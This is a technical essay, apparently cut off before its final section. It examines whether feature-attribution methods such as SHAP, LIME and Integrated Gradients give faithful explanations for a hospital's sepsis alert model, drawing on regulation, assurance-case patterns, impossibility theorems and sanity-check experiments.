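In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) identify eight groups who may want explanations: people affected by a prediction, end users, expert users, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. They also list six purposes for explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. They based these categories on their experience working with developers, industry and regulators,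 and would welcome empirical studies to check them.

They then match people and purposes with possible methods. Four of their groups apply directly to the sepsis model:

| Who | Purpose | When | Methods they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidence, compliance | Before installation | Simple models that people can read, inputs altered to fool the model, influential training cases |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After an incident | SHAP, counterfactual explanations, shuffling an input to see how much performance drops |
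| Doctor | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the alert | Simple models, counterfactual explanations, shuffling an input |
| Patient | Challenge | With the decision | SHAP, a similar method for neural networks, simple models |

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have had a different result, such as the same patient with lower lactate and no alert. McDermid and colleagues think such explanations may be especially useful when a doctor disagrees with a model, perhaps because the doctor has seen a biopsy result that isn't in the model's input.

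SHAP appears in the table's rows for the investigator and the patient but not in the doctor's. McDermid and colleagues call the table illustrative, and they use an attribution method in an example meant for clinicians, so the omission doesn't rule out using SHAP on the ward. But the hospital can't assume that a method suited to an investigator with a week to spare will also suit a doctor who has only a minute.

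Simple models appear in the rows for the regulator, the doctor and the patient, which raises the question of whether the hospital should be explaining a complex model at all. Ward quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls it "a myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. McDermid and colleagues reply that simple models are less powerful than many others and might not perform well enough. The hospital could settle this for its own patients by building a simple model and comparing it with the complex one.

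McDermid and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which describe how a model produced a prediction, from normative ones, which give good reasons for a decision. If age raised a patient's score, SHAP can show by how much. Even with a perfect SHAP chart, a patient who asks whether age *should* count needs an answer from the people who chose the training data and approved the model.

Rewording an explanation for each audience doesn't make it more faithful to the model. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a system that puts the SHAP scores for a prediction on a digital card, together with a profile of the reader. One software agent plans the explanation, another writes it and a third reviews it. All versions use the same scores, so a doctor's version and a patient's version shouldn't contradict each other. But if the scores are unfaithful, both versions will repeat the error,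 and good writing will make it more convincing.

### An argument pattern for interpretability

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, propose an argument pattern, which is a reusable template for part of an assurance case. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives its top claim:

The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}.

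The author replaces the words in braces. "Interpretable" might become "transparent" or "explainable after the event by a post-hoc method", and the context covers the time, the setting and the audience. Ward and Habli tell authors to ask why the project needs interpretability and to set requirements before making the claim, and the purpose comes from that work. "Sufficiently" stays, and its meaning has to come from the requirements.

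For the sepsis model, the top claim might be that version 3.2 is sufficiently explainable to ward doctors at the time of an alert. Ward's York guidance breaks the work beneath such a claim into steps, which the hospital can turn into lower claims:

| Lower claim | What "we ran SHAP" contributes |
|---|---|
| **Requirement:** the hospital has established who needs to understand the alerts, and why | Nothing |
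| **Type:** explanations of single alerts would meet that need | Nothing |
| **Method:** the software uses a suitable method to explain each alert | Shows that staff used a method, but not that it is suitable |
| **Delivery:** doctors receive the explanations in time and in a usable format | Nothing |
| **Audience:** doctors interpret the explanations correctly | Nothing |
| **Faithfulness:** the explanations match what the model computes | Nothing |

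The hospital sets the audience, purpose and standard for explanations in the *requirement*. Interviews with ward doctors or records of how they responded to earlier warning systems could support these choices.

*Type* depends on the requirement. In Ward's example, people must be able to explain individual decisions after an accident to identify its cause, so the type is a method that identifies the important inputs. If the hospital were mainly worried that the model might behave badly on a new group of patients, it would need an explanation of the whole model instead.

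*Method* is the only place where SHAP enters, and Ward notes that a team may end up choosing a transparent model instead.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) treats *delivery*, the form an explanation takes, as a separate design decision because it affects how well people understand the explanation and how much they rely on it. Turning SHAP scores into sentences may make them easier to read, but the paper warns that written explanations are prone to fabrication and selective emphasis.

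*Audience* and *faithfulness* need separate evidence. Watching doctors use the display would support one, and experiments on the model would support the other.

*Ethical Assurance* finds the pattern useful but objects that it treats interpretability as a means to safety. A case might then leave out a patient's wish to give informed consent unless someone could link it to a safety outcome. The paper accepts that the pattern may extend beyond safety, since people using it begin by asking why they need interpretability and could answer "consent". The Alan Turing Institute starts from a wider set of goals, and its report on digital mental health technology offers separate patterns for claims about fairness and explainability.

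*Ethical Assurance* also warns that a pattern may suit only the kind of system from which its authors generalized.

### What the rules ask for

Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. This specifies who must be able to interpret the system (deployers), what they must be able to interpret (its output) and why (to use it appropriately). But a deployer is often an organisation, so a hospital, for example, still has to decide which of its staff must be able to interpret an alert. The word "sufficiently" also sets no measurable standard.

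Harmonised standards are supposed to define what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice. According to *The Explainability Trilemma*, the European committee writing them missed its original August 2025 target. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027. The Council and the Parliament adopted their positions in March 2026 and began negotiating the final text.

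In June 2024, the regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define explainability as the degree to which a system's logic "can be explained in a way that a person can understand". They say manufacturers should communicate how the model reaches its outputs, but only "when this information is available and easily understood", so a manufacturer whose model nobody understands could argue that the information isn't available.

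JSP 936, a British defence policy document from November 2024, requires relevant individuals to "understand AI systems and their outputs" and developers to justify and document their design choices. A February 2026 handbook adds compulsory model cards, which are standard summaries of a model, and tests whose results address identified risks.

None of these requirements specifies an explanation method or a score that an explanation must reach. American credit law is more specific about when an explanation is required, since a lender that refuses a loan must explain the refusal to the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement* reports that researchers have proposed using algorithms to write these explanations, so it is important to know whether they are faithful.

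### Should regulators name a method?

Vague rules make it tempting to treat running a tool such as SHAP as proof that a system is explainable, because they set no numerical threshold that the result could fail to meet. *The Explainability Trilemma* argues that flexible rules become ambiguous without a shared way to document choices, and that organisations will then handle the trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness in their own ways or, more likely, not at all.

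The same article accepts that regulators have good reasons for leaving methods open, since suitable techniques differ between settings. The state of the research also supports leaving the choice open. Chen and Storchan found no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation is correct, and they cite comparisons in which different methods agreed poorly with one another. McDermid and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would codify the choice of methods soon.

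Requiring a specific method could also make the problem worse. If Article 13 required SHAP, the hospital could satisfy the regulator by showing that it ran SHAP, and would have even less reason to find out what its doctors understood. Requiring a faithfulness score would be better, but several definitions of faithfulness disagree, so for now regulators would have to pick one without a settled reason for preferring it.

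Without prescribing a method, regulators could ask for more than they do now by requiring suppliers to state who must understand what, for which purpose and when, and to report a test that could have given an unfavourable result. *The Explainability Trilemma* proposes that assurance cases record how much explanation error the organisation has accepted, on which kinds of patients or other inputs the explanations are reliable, how staff will notice if those inputs change, and what part the explanations play in decisions. A hospital could still give a poor answer, such as "reassurance" for the purpose, but an inspector could then challenge that specific answer.

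## What SHAP and similar methods compute

The hospital has to know what SHAP's scores represent before it can judge whether they are faithful. The scores are based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the result of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it.

### Dividing a result among contributors

In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to American insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) illustrates the method with a three-seat kayak. In an hour, Alice covers 5 km alone, Bob 4 km and Carol 6 km. In the same time, Alice and Bob together cover 7 km, Alice and Carol 8 km, Bob and Carol 7 km, and all three 9 km.

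Alice's share is the average distance she adds over the six orders in which the crew could board. She adds 5 km in the two orders where she is first, 3 km when only Bob is already aboard, 2 km when only Carol is, and 2 km in the two orders where she is last. The average is 19/6, or about 3.17 km. Bob's share is about 2.17 km and Carol's is about 3.67 km, and the exact shares add up to 9 km.

The general formula is:

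φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share of contributor i, called its Shapley value.
- n is the number of contributors.
- S is a group that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum Σ runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the result that group S achieves without the others. The function v is called the value function.
- The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1.
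- The second bracket is what i adds on joining S.

SHAP treats a model's inputs as the contributors and its output for one patient as the result to be divided among them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method and proved that only these scores have all three of these properties. The scores and a baseline add up to the output. A missing input scores zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score does not fall. But the proof takes the value function as given, so a different value function can produce different scores with the same three properties.

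### What it means to remove an input

Most models cannot run without a lactate value, so SHAP "removes" lactate by filling in values from other patients and averaging the model's outputs. There are two main ways to choose those values.

The *interventional* version draws them without regard to the inputs it has kept:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here f is the model, x_S is the patient's own values for the inputs in S, X_rest is values for the remaining inputs drawn from a background set of patients, and E means the average. The *conditional* version uses only patients who match this one on the inputs in S, which preserves the correlations in the data:

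v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a model has two inputs and simply outputs the first, so f = x₁. In the data x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and both are 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest. For a patient with the input (1, 1), the averages are:

| Inputs kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever input comes first adds 0.5, because knowing either one is enough to tell that the output is 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 0.25. Two methods with the same tool name therefore give x₂, which the model ignores, scores of 0 and 0.25.

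Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to support the interventional version. They argue that an explanation of a model should describe how the output changes when someone changes the model's inputs, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages, but because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the inputs are independent. That assumption turns the conditional version into the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues therefore defend the calculation that the software mostly performed over SHAP's original conditional definition.

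### Which version to use

The interventional version also has a weakness. Sheh gives the example of a model that uses age and height to assess a one-year-old. To remove height, SHAP runs the model on one-year-olds of every height in the data, including six feet. The training data contained no six-foot one-year-olds, so the model's output for them may be close to random, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

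Suppose a second model in the copy example multiplies its inputs, so f = x₁ × x₂. It gives the same output as the first model for every real patient, since the inputs are always both 0 or both 1. Its interventional scores for (1, 1) are 0.25 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 and 0, entirely because of inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, so they do not distinguish a model that ignores x₂ from one that uses it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the versions a "catch-22", because the conditional version avoids unrealistic inputs but requires an additional model of how the inputs are related.

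*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general. The interventional version is better for someone who wants to know what a program does with its inputs, because that requires scores that are true to the model. The conditional version may suit someone using the model to study the world, such as a researcher looking for the genes involved in a blood cancer. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that conditional scores identified more of the true underlying variables.

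The hospital's question is mostly of the first kind. Suppose doctors nearly always order antibiotics along with a blood culture, and the sepsis model reads only the culture order. Conditional SHAP would attribute part of the score to the antibiotics, and a ward doctor could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model responds to them.

Another version compares the patient with a single reference case instead of an average. For the first model in the copy example, a reference of (0, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0, while a reference of (1, 1) gives 0 and 0. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases scores on the effect of actively setting an input, including its effects on the other inputs. That gives 0.5 and 0 if x₁ causes x₂, and 0.25 each if x₂ causes x₁. In the post *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England consider the conditional and causal versions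 largely impractical for routine use. Conditional scores require an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, and causal scores require a diagram of what causes what, which most projects don't have.

### Inputs that matter only together

An exclusive-or model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is 1 for half the patients, so that the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP agree. The average output is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when only one input is known. For the input (1, 0), the output is 1, so whichever input is added second gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input scores 0.25.

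These scores equal the conditional scores in the copy example, where the input that came *first* added everything. A chart would show the same two bars of 0.25 for both models, even though changing x₂ does nothing in the copy model and changing either input reverses the output in the exclusive-or model.

The sign of a score can also mislead. For (1, 1) the exclusive-or model outputs 0, and both inputs score −0.25. The value x₁ = 1 therefore raised the output for one patient and lowered it for another, and its average score over all patients is zero.

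Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, try to bring order to this by asking what it would mean for an input to be *irrelevant*. They distinguish several senses, three of which are enough to separate the two models:

| Sense of "irrelevant" | Copy model, x₁ | Copy model, x₂ | Exclusive-or, either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it never changes the output | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
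| On its own, it carries no information about the output | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| It adds no information once the other input is known | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |

No column of the table has the same entry in every row. If the hospital's file says that a patient's ethnicity "had no importance" in the sepsis model, a reviewer therefore has to ask which row the author meant. The model might never read ethnicity but still use a postcode that reveals it.

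### LIME, gradients and attention

LIME, which is slightly older than SHAP, generates many variations on the patient, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that this procedure produces Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, and they called that version Kernel SHAP. With LIME's usual weights, the scores need not add up to the model's output.

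Gradient methods use the slope of the model's output, which is how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a reference case to the patient, then multiplies that average by the distance between the two.

Suppose a model uses only lactate. Its score is 0.1 below a level of about 2, climbs steeply there to 0.7, and then stays flat. Half of all patients are on each side of the climb, so the average score is 0.4. For a patient with a lactate of 4, the methods give:

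| Method | Score for lactate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.3 | How far the output is above average |
| Gradient | 0 | The effect of a tiny change |
| Integrated Gradients, reference of 1 | 0.6 | The difference from a patient at 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference of 3 | 0 | The difference from a patient at 3 |
| LIME, variations from 3.5 to 4.5 | 0 | The trend close to the patient |
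| LIME, variations from 1 to 7 | Above 0 | The trend over a wide range |

All these numbers are correct. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to such choices and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

Attention maps display weights that language models and many recent image models compute as they process an input. These weights determine how much each part of the input feeds into the next step of processing, and unlike LIME's formula, they are part of the model itself. But The Burden of Proof points out that a weight shows only the size of an influence, so a heavily weighted word may have counted for the prediction or against it.

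### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby changes

In general, a doctor can't infer from lactate's attribution score of 0.3 that a lower lactate would lower the patient's risk score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients normally have both properties.

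The theorem also has two premises. First, the input must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, for any given behaviour near the patient, the class of possible models must include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second premise.

Under these conditions, anyone who uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of nearby behaviour, such as rising and falling, faces the limit

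specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. Someone who recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time must therefore mistake some falling model for a rising one at least 80% of the time. Tossing a weighted coin does equally well.

A SHAP score can't establish whether a model's output would rise or fall if an input increased. For a model with one input, the score is the model's output for a patient minus its average output. Suppose two models use only lactate, and both output 0.7 at a lactate of 4, but near 4 one model's output rises with lactate and the other's falls. We can adjust both models far away from 4 so that each has an average output of 0.4. Both then give a score of 0.3 at a lactate of 4, so a doctor couldn't tell from the score which model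 the ward is using.

The guarantee is about the worst case in a class of models, and a hospital has only one model. Experiments would have to show whether training tends to produce models whose scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues have one result about averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve and suitable baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 does not match the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

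The theorem does not apply to linear models, and plain gradients answer the question correctly if the change is small enough. The theorem also does not cover conditional SHAP, which Bilodeau and colleagues leave to future work. The copy example shows why conditional SHAP needs separate treatment. A linear method would have to give x₂ a score of zero, but conditional SHAP gives it 0.25. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) starts from nearly the opposite premise and proves that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

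The theorem concerns the consequences of a method satisfying both completeness and linearity, which is possible. Some later accounts misstate this. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state their question precisely and then answer it by running the model. Suppose a user wants to know if a 5% change in one input can move the output by at least 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs at randomly chosen values would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs that may change together, and ten inputs require roughly 20,000 runs. A doctor who wonders whether a normal lactate result would cancel the alert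 can find out with one run.

### A zero for the input that decides

Caraker and colleagues credit Huang and Marques-Silva with showing in 2024 that SHAP can misrank features in models with true-or-false inputs. In that line of work, an input is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. A set is minimal if leaving out any member breaks the guarantee.

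A small model shows what can go wrong. It has two independent inputs, each 1 for half the patients, and gives these risk scores:

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

For a patient with (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees a score of 0.2 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The average output is 0.3. It becomes 0.2 if we know only x₁, and 0.1 if we know only x₂. Learning x₁ first therefore lowers the average by 0.1, and learning it after x₂ raises the average by 0.1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the mean of these two changes, which is zero. The Shapley value of x₂ is −0.1, although changing x₂ would not affect this patient's score.

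A corrected Shapley score keeps the formula but replaces the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the values in S guarantee the output, and 0 if they don't. Now x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Only inputs that belong to a minimal guaranteeing set can turn a set that doesn't guarantee the output into one that does. Irrelevant inputs therefore always score zero, and relevant ones always score above zero.

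The correction shows that the fault comes from the value function, not from Shapley's method of dividing the value among the inputs. The corrected scores also measure something different, since they no longer add up to the patient's risk score. Establishing a guarantee requires considering every combination of the other inputs, including combinations no real patient could have, and this may be infeasible for a large model.

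### Exact scores and stable rankings

The formula adds up a term for every group of inputs, and 40 inputs form about 1.1 trillion groups, counting those with and without the input in question. Faster methods exist for some models, but The Burden of Proof cites a proof that computing exact SHAP values is "#P-hard" in general, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works for all models. Software therefore usually samples some of the groups and estimates the rest.

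This limit is the easiest to avoid. For a linear model, each input's SHAP value is just its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For models built from decision trees, which are common in hospitals and banks, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly. If the sepsis model is made of trees, the hospital can rule out sampling error altogether. It would still have to choose between the interventional and conditional versions, and exact computation doesn't correct a wrong choice.

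Retraining causes a different problem. Caraker and colleagues prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (ranking every pair). They assume that equally good models can rely on the inputs in opposite orders. In the copy example, a model that outputs x₂ is just as accurate as one that outputs x₁. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to reverse, so it isn't stable. Ranking the two inputs as tied would avoid the reversal, but the ranking would no longer be complete.

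The proposed remedy is to average SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and to report ties. That would suit a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict sepsis, but not the ward display, because the average describes a family of models and the alert came from one of them. The theorem doesn't affect a hospital that leaves version 3.2 unchanged, but the hospital can't assume that its findings about lactate also apply to version 3.3.

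### Any simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) examines how accurate an explanation can be, whatever method produces it. Rao measures the complexity of a function f by K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that calculates it. If f is the model, an explanation is a function g that imitates it. The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) < K(f) − c, for a constant c that doesn't depend on the model, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

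The function g must differ from f on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the short program for g would also calculate f, so f would not need a longer program.

The theorem has limited bearing on SHAP charts. A chart for one patient isn't meant to predict the model's output for all others, so it isn't an explanation in Rao's sense. A large model also may not be complex in the relevant way, since millions of parameters can add up to a simple rule. And the theorem's conclusion holds even if the only disagreement is on a patient who could never exist.

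Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. *The Explainability Trilemma* presents this trilemma to assurance engineers. Its proof is weaker than that of the complexity gap. Rao needs the error to exceed whatever counts as negligible, but the lower bound is only the smallest possible gap between the model's output and a different output. For an alert that is either on or off, that gap is 1, so a single disagreement on any input counts as the largest possible error. For a continuous risk score, the gap can be arbitrarily small. The bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, so it gives no reason to expect larger errors from more complex models. Rao asserts that the error becomes significant but doesn't derive this. The trilemma holds if "negligible error" means no disagreement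 on any input, but a regulator would probably care more about errors on actual patients.

### Disagreement on the patients who matter

Rao separates these two meanings. *Worst-case error* is the largest disagreement on any possible input, and *expected error* is the average disagreement over the inputs that actually occur. An explanation can have a very large worst-case error and an expected error of zero, for example if it differs from the model only on patients with a temperature of 60°C. *The Explainability Trilemma* calls accuracy on the inputs met in use "distributional fidelity", and notes that it lasts only as long as those inputs stay the same. A new patient population or sensor could produce inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree.

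An average can also hide a bad result for a small group. Suppose a short list of rules matches the sepsis model's alerts for 1,960 of 2,000 past patients, or 98%. If 30 of the 40 mismatches are among the hospital's 50 dialysis patients, the rules match the model for only 40% of that group. The hospital would need to report the result for dialysis patients separately, and it could not have learned from a theorem that this was the group to check.

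Real patient data make the task easier in one respect, because the measurements are correlated and so fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Rao proves that, for a smooth model, the limit on an explanation's length depends on the number of dimensions the data occupy. If a model has 1,000 inputs but its data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the limit grows with the tenth power of 1/error rather than the thousandth. For an error of 0.1, the tenth power is still ten billion.

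Rao also argues that explaining a model near one patient takes far less information than explaining it everywhere. The proof is convincing when the neighbourhood is so small that one constant value describes the model well enough. It divides larger neighbourhoods into pieces but doesn't count the information needed to record the model's value in each piece.

### A narrower question

The usual defence of SHAP accepts most of this mathematics and replies that the scores are correct answers to a narrower question. Caraker and colleagues, for example, attribute unstable rankings to explaining one model at a time, and accept that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly. In the example where the deciding input scored zero, its effects on the average did cancel out. Sheh adds that an explanation that reflects the model but makes no sense in reality is a good explanation of what may be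 a bad model. SHAP is therefore not at fault if it shows that the sepsis model relies on blood-culture orders.

This defence is sound as long as readers know what question the scores answer. To make that possible, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions along with their assumptions. For the hospital, a measured claim that met this standard might read: "For this alert from version 3.2, interventional SHAP, with 2,000 past admissions as the background, gave lactate a score of 0.3." A reviewer could reproduce that number, but a ward doctor with a minute to spare would see only a bar labelled "lactate" and would probably take it as the answer to a different question.

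## Experiments on whether attributions are faithful and useful

Researchers test attribution methods by changing something about a model or its data and checking whether the scores respond as they should. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, for which an attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the highest scores. A hospital could try most of the same experiments on its own sepsis model, but the image results don't transfer directly to SHAP scores for a model that uses a few dozen measurements.

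### Scrambling the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Replacing them with random numbers erases that learning, so an explanation of the network's output should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether this happens. They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

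Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier. The outline of a bird seems a good explanation of the label "bird", so someone looking at the maps would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

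The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison took the signs of the scores into account. The bird was still recognisable in the map after several layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs were scrambled. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. A display that colours pixels only by the size of their scores would hide the change in signs.

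*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the randomisation check for reasons other than ignoring the model, and cites research in which the choice of task affected the outcome. The choice of similarity measure can also affect the outcome. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the check to the SplitLRP method, the rank correlation between maps before and after randomisation was about 1.00, which suggests that the maps had not changed, but another similarity measure gave only 0.45 to 0.56.

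Researchers have also applied the check beyond saliency maps. Sparse autoencoders split a language model's internal activity into thousands of "features". Researchers often ask another language model to describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with randomised copies. In many settings, the copies' features scored about as well as the originals'. A control that replaced each word with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the scoring does measure something. But the random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. A description can therefore score highly because it is accurate, even if the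 model has learned nothing interesting.

SHAP computes its scores by running the model, so it would normally pass a randomisation check whether or not its scores were faithful enough for the ward. By the confirmation measures described earlier, a pass would give the hospital very little evidence that the scores were faithful enough.

### Shifting the data

Suppose the hospital's software starts recording temperatures in kelvin, which adds 273.15 to every Celsius reading. If the model's first step computes wx + b, where x is the temperature, engineers can replace b with b − 273.15w to keep every prediction the same, and the explanations should stay the same too.

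Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made this kind of change to a classifier of handwritten digits by subtracting 1 from every pixel value and adjusting the network to compensate. Maps from plain gradients and Guided Backprop stayed the same, but those from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero changed. The thermometer example shows why. If the model's score rises by 0.1 per degree, gradient times input gives a patient's temperature of 39°C an attribution of 3.9 in Celsius and 31.2 in kelvin.

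Integrated Gradients passed when the reference was an all-black image, because adding the constant also shifted the value for "black". Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the constant with a checkered pattern added to every image, which also left the predictions unchanged. The pattern appeared in the attribution maps with either reference.

Interventional SHAP would pass the thermometer test if someone also converted the background patients' temperatures to kelvin. Otherwise, SHAP would compare a patient at 312 with an average of 37, and the temperature bar would be meaningless. The hospital could check for this in an afternoon, but it should run other tests too, since Guided Backprop passed this one and failed the randomisation test.

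*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) tests SHAP and LIME on models that predict food crises in Madagascar. It measures whether explanations stay similar when the data contain a little noise (stability) and how well they match the model (fidelity). It reports that explanations could be unstable or empty even when predictions were near-perfect. It also combines stability and fidelity into one "Trust Score", but a hospital would do better to report them separately, because a chart that is identical for every patient is perfectly stable however poorly it matches the model.

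### Removing the inputs that matter

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs a model relies on, removing those inputs should make the model's predictions worse. But a photograph full of greyed-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the predictions may get worse whatever the patches cover.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they greyed out a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unfamiliar.

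They therefore proposed to remove the highest-ranked pixels from every image, retrain the network, and judge each attribution method by how far accuracy fell. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better, one that squares the scores before averaging them and one that uses their variance.

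Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new network is not the one being explained. In the earlier example, a model used x₁ and ignored x₂, an exact copy of it. A faithful explanation would rank x₁ first, but if we removed x₁ and retrained, the new model would use x₂ and lose no accuracy. The correct explanation would then fail the benchmark. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can cause this, and suggest removing different proportions of the inputs to detect it. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that the procedure measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy overall, whereas a ward doctor wants an explanation of one alert.

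A map's shape also affects its score on the benchmark. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a picture with scattered holes remains recognisable, while one large hole can hide the whole object. When half the pixels in each bird photograph were removed at random, a retrained network was still 71% accurate. When the missing half was a single rectangle in a random place, accuracy fell to 28%. The rectangle therefore scores much better as an explanation, although it was placed without using the model.

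This casts some doubt on Hooker and colleagues' ranking. They noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. This difference may explain part of the two methods' advantage.

Many researchers still remove pixels without retraining, so they have to choose what to fill the gaps with. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking changed with the filling. They also proved that this happens for simple linear models, where filling with zeros favours Integrated Gradients and adding random noise favours plain gradients. A researcher could therefore choose the filling to favour a particular method.

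Starting from a filled-in image and restoring the most important pixels gave a more stable ranking, but about 80% of the score then came from highly unfamiliar images. None of the existing fillings that Picard and colleagues tested could both remove information and keep the images familiar. They designed a new filling for each model, which improved the trade-off.

Another answer is to restrict the test to changes that the model has learned to handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of certain changes and the model's training included those changes. This is practical for the sepsis model because many patients never have a lactate test. If the developers trained the model on records with missing results, removing lactate from a record produces one similar to those it was trained on.

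### Getting the direction wrong

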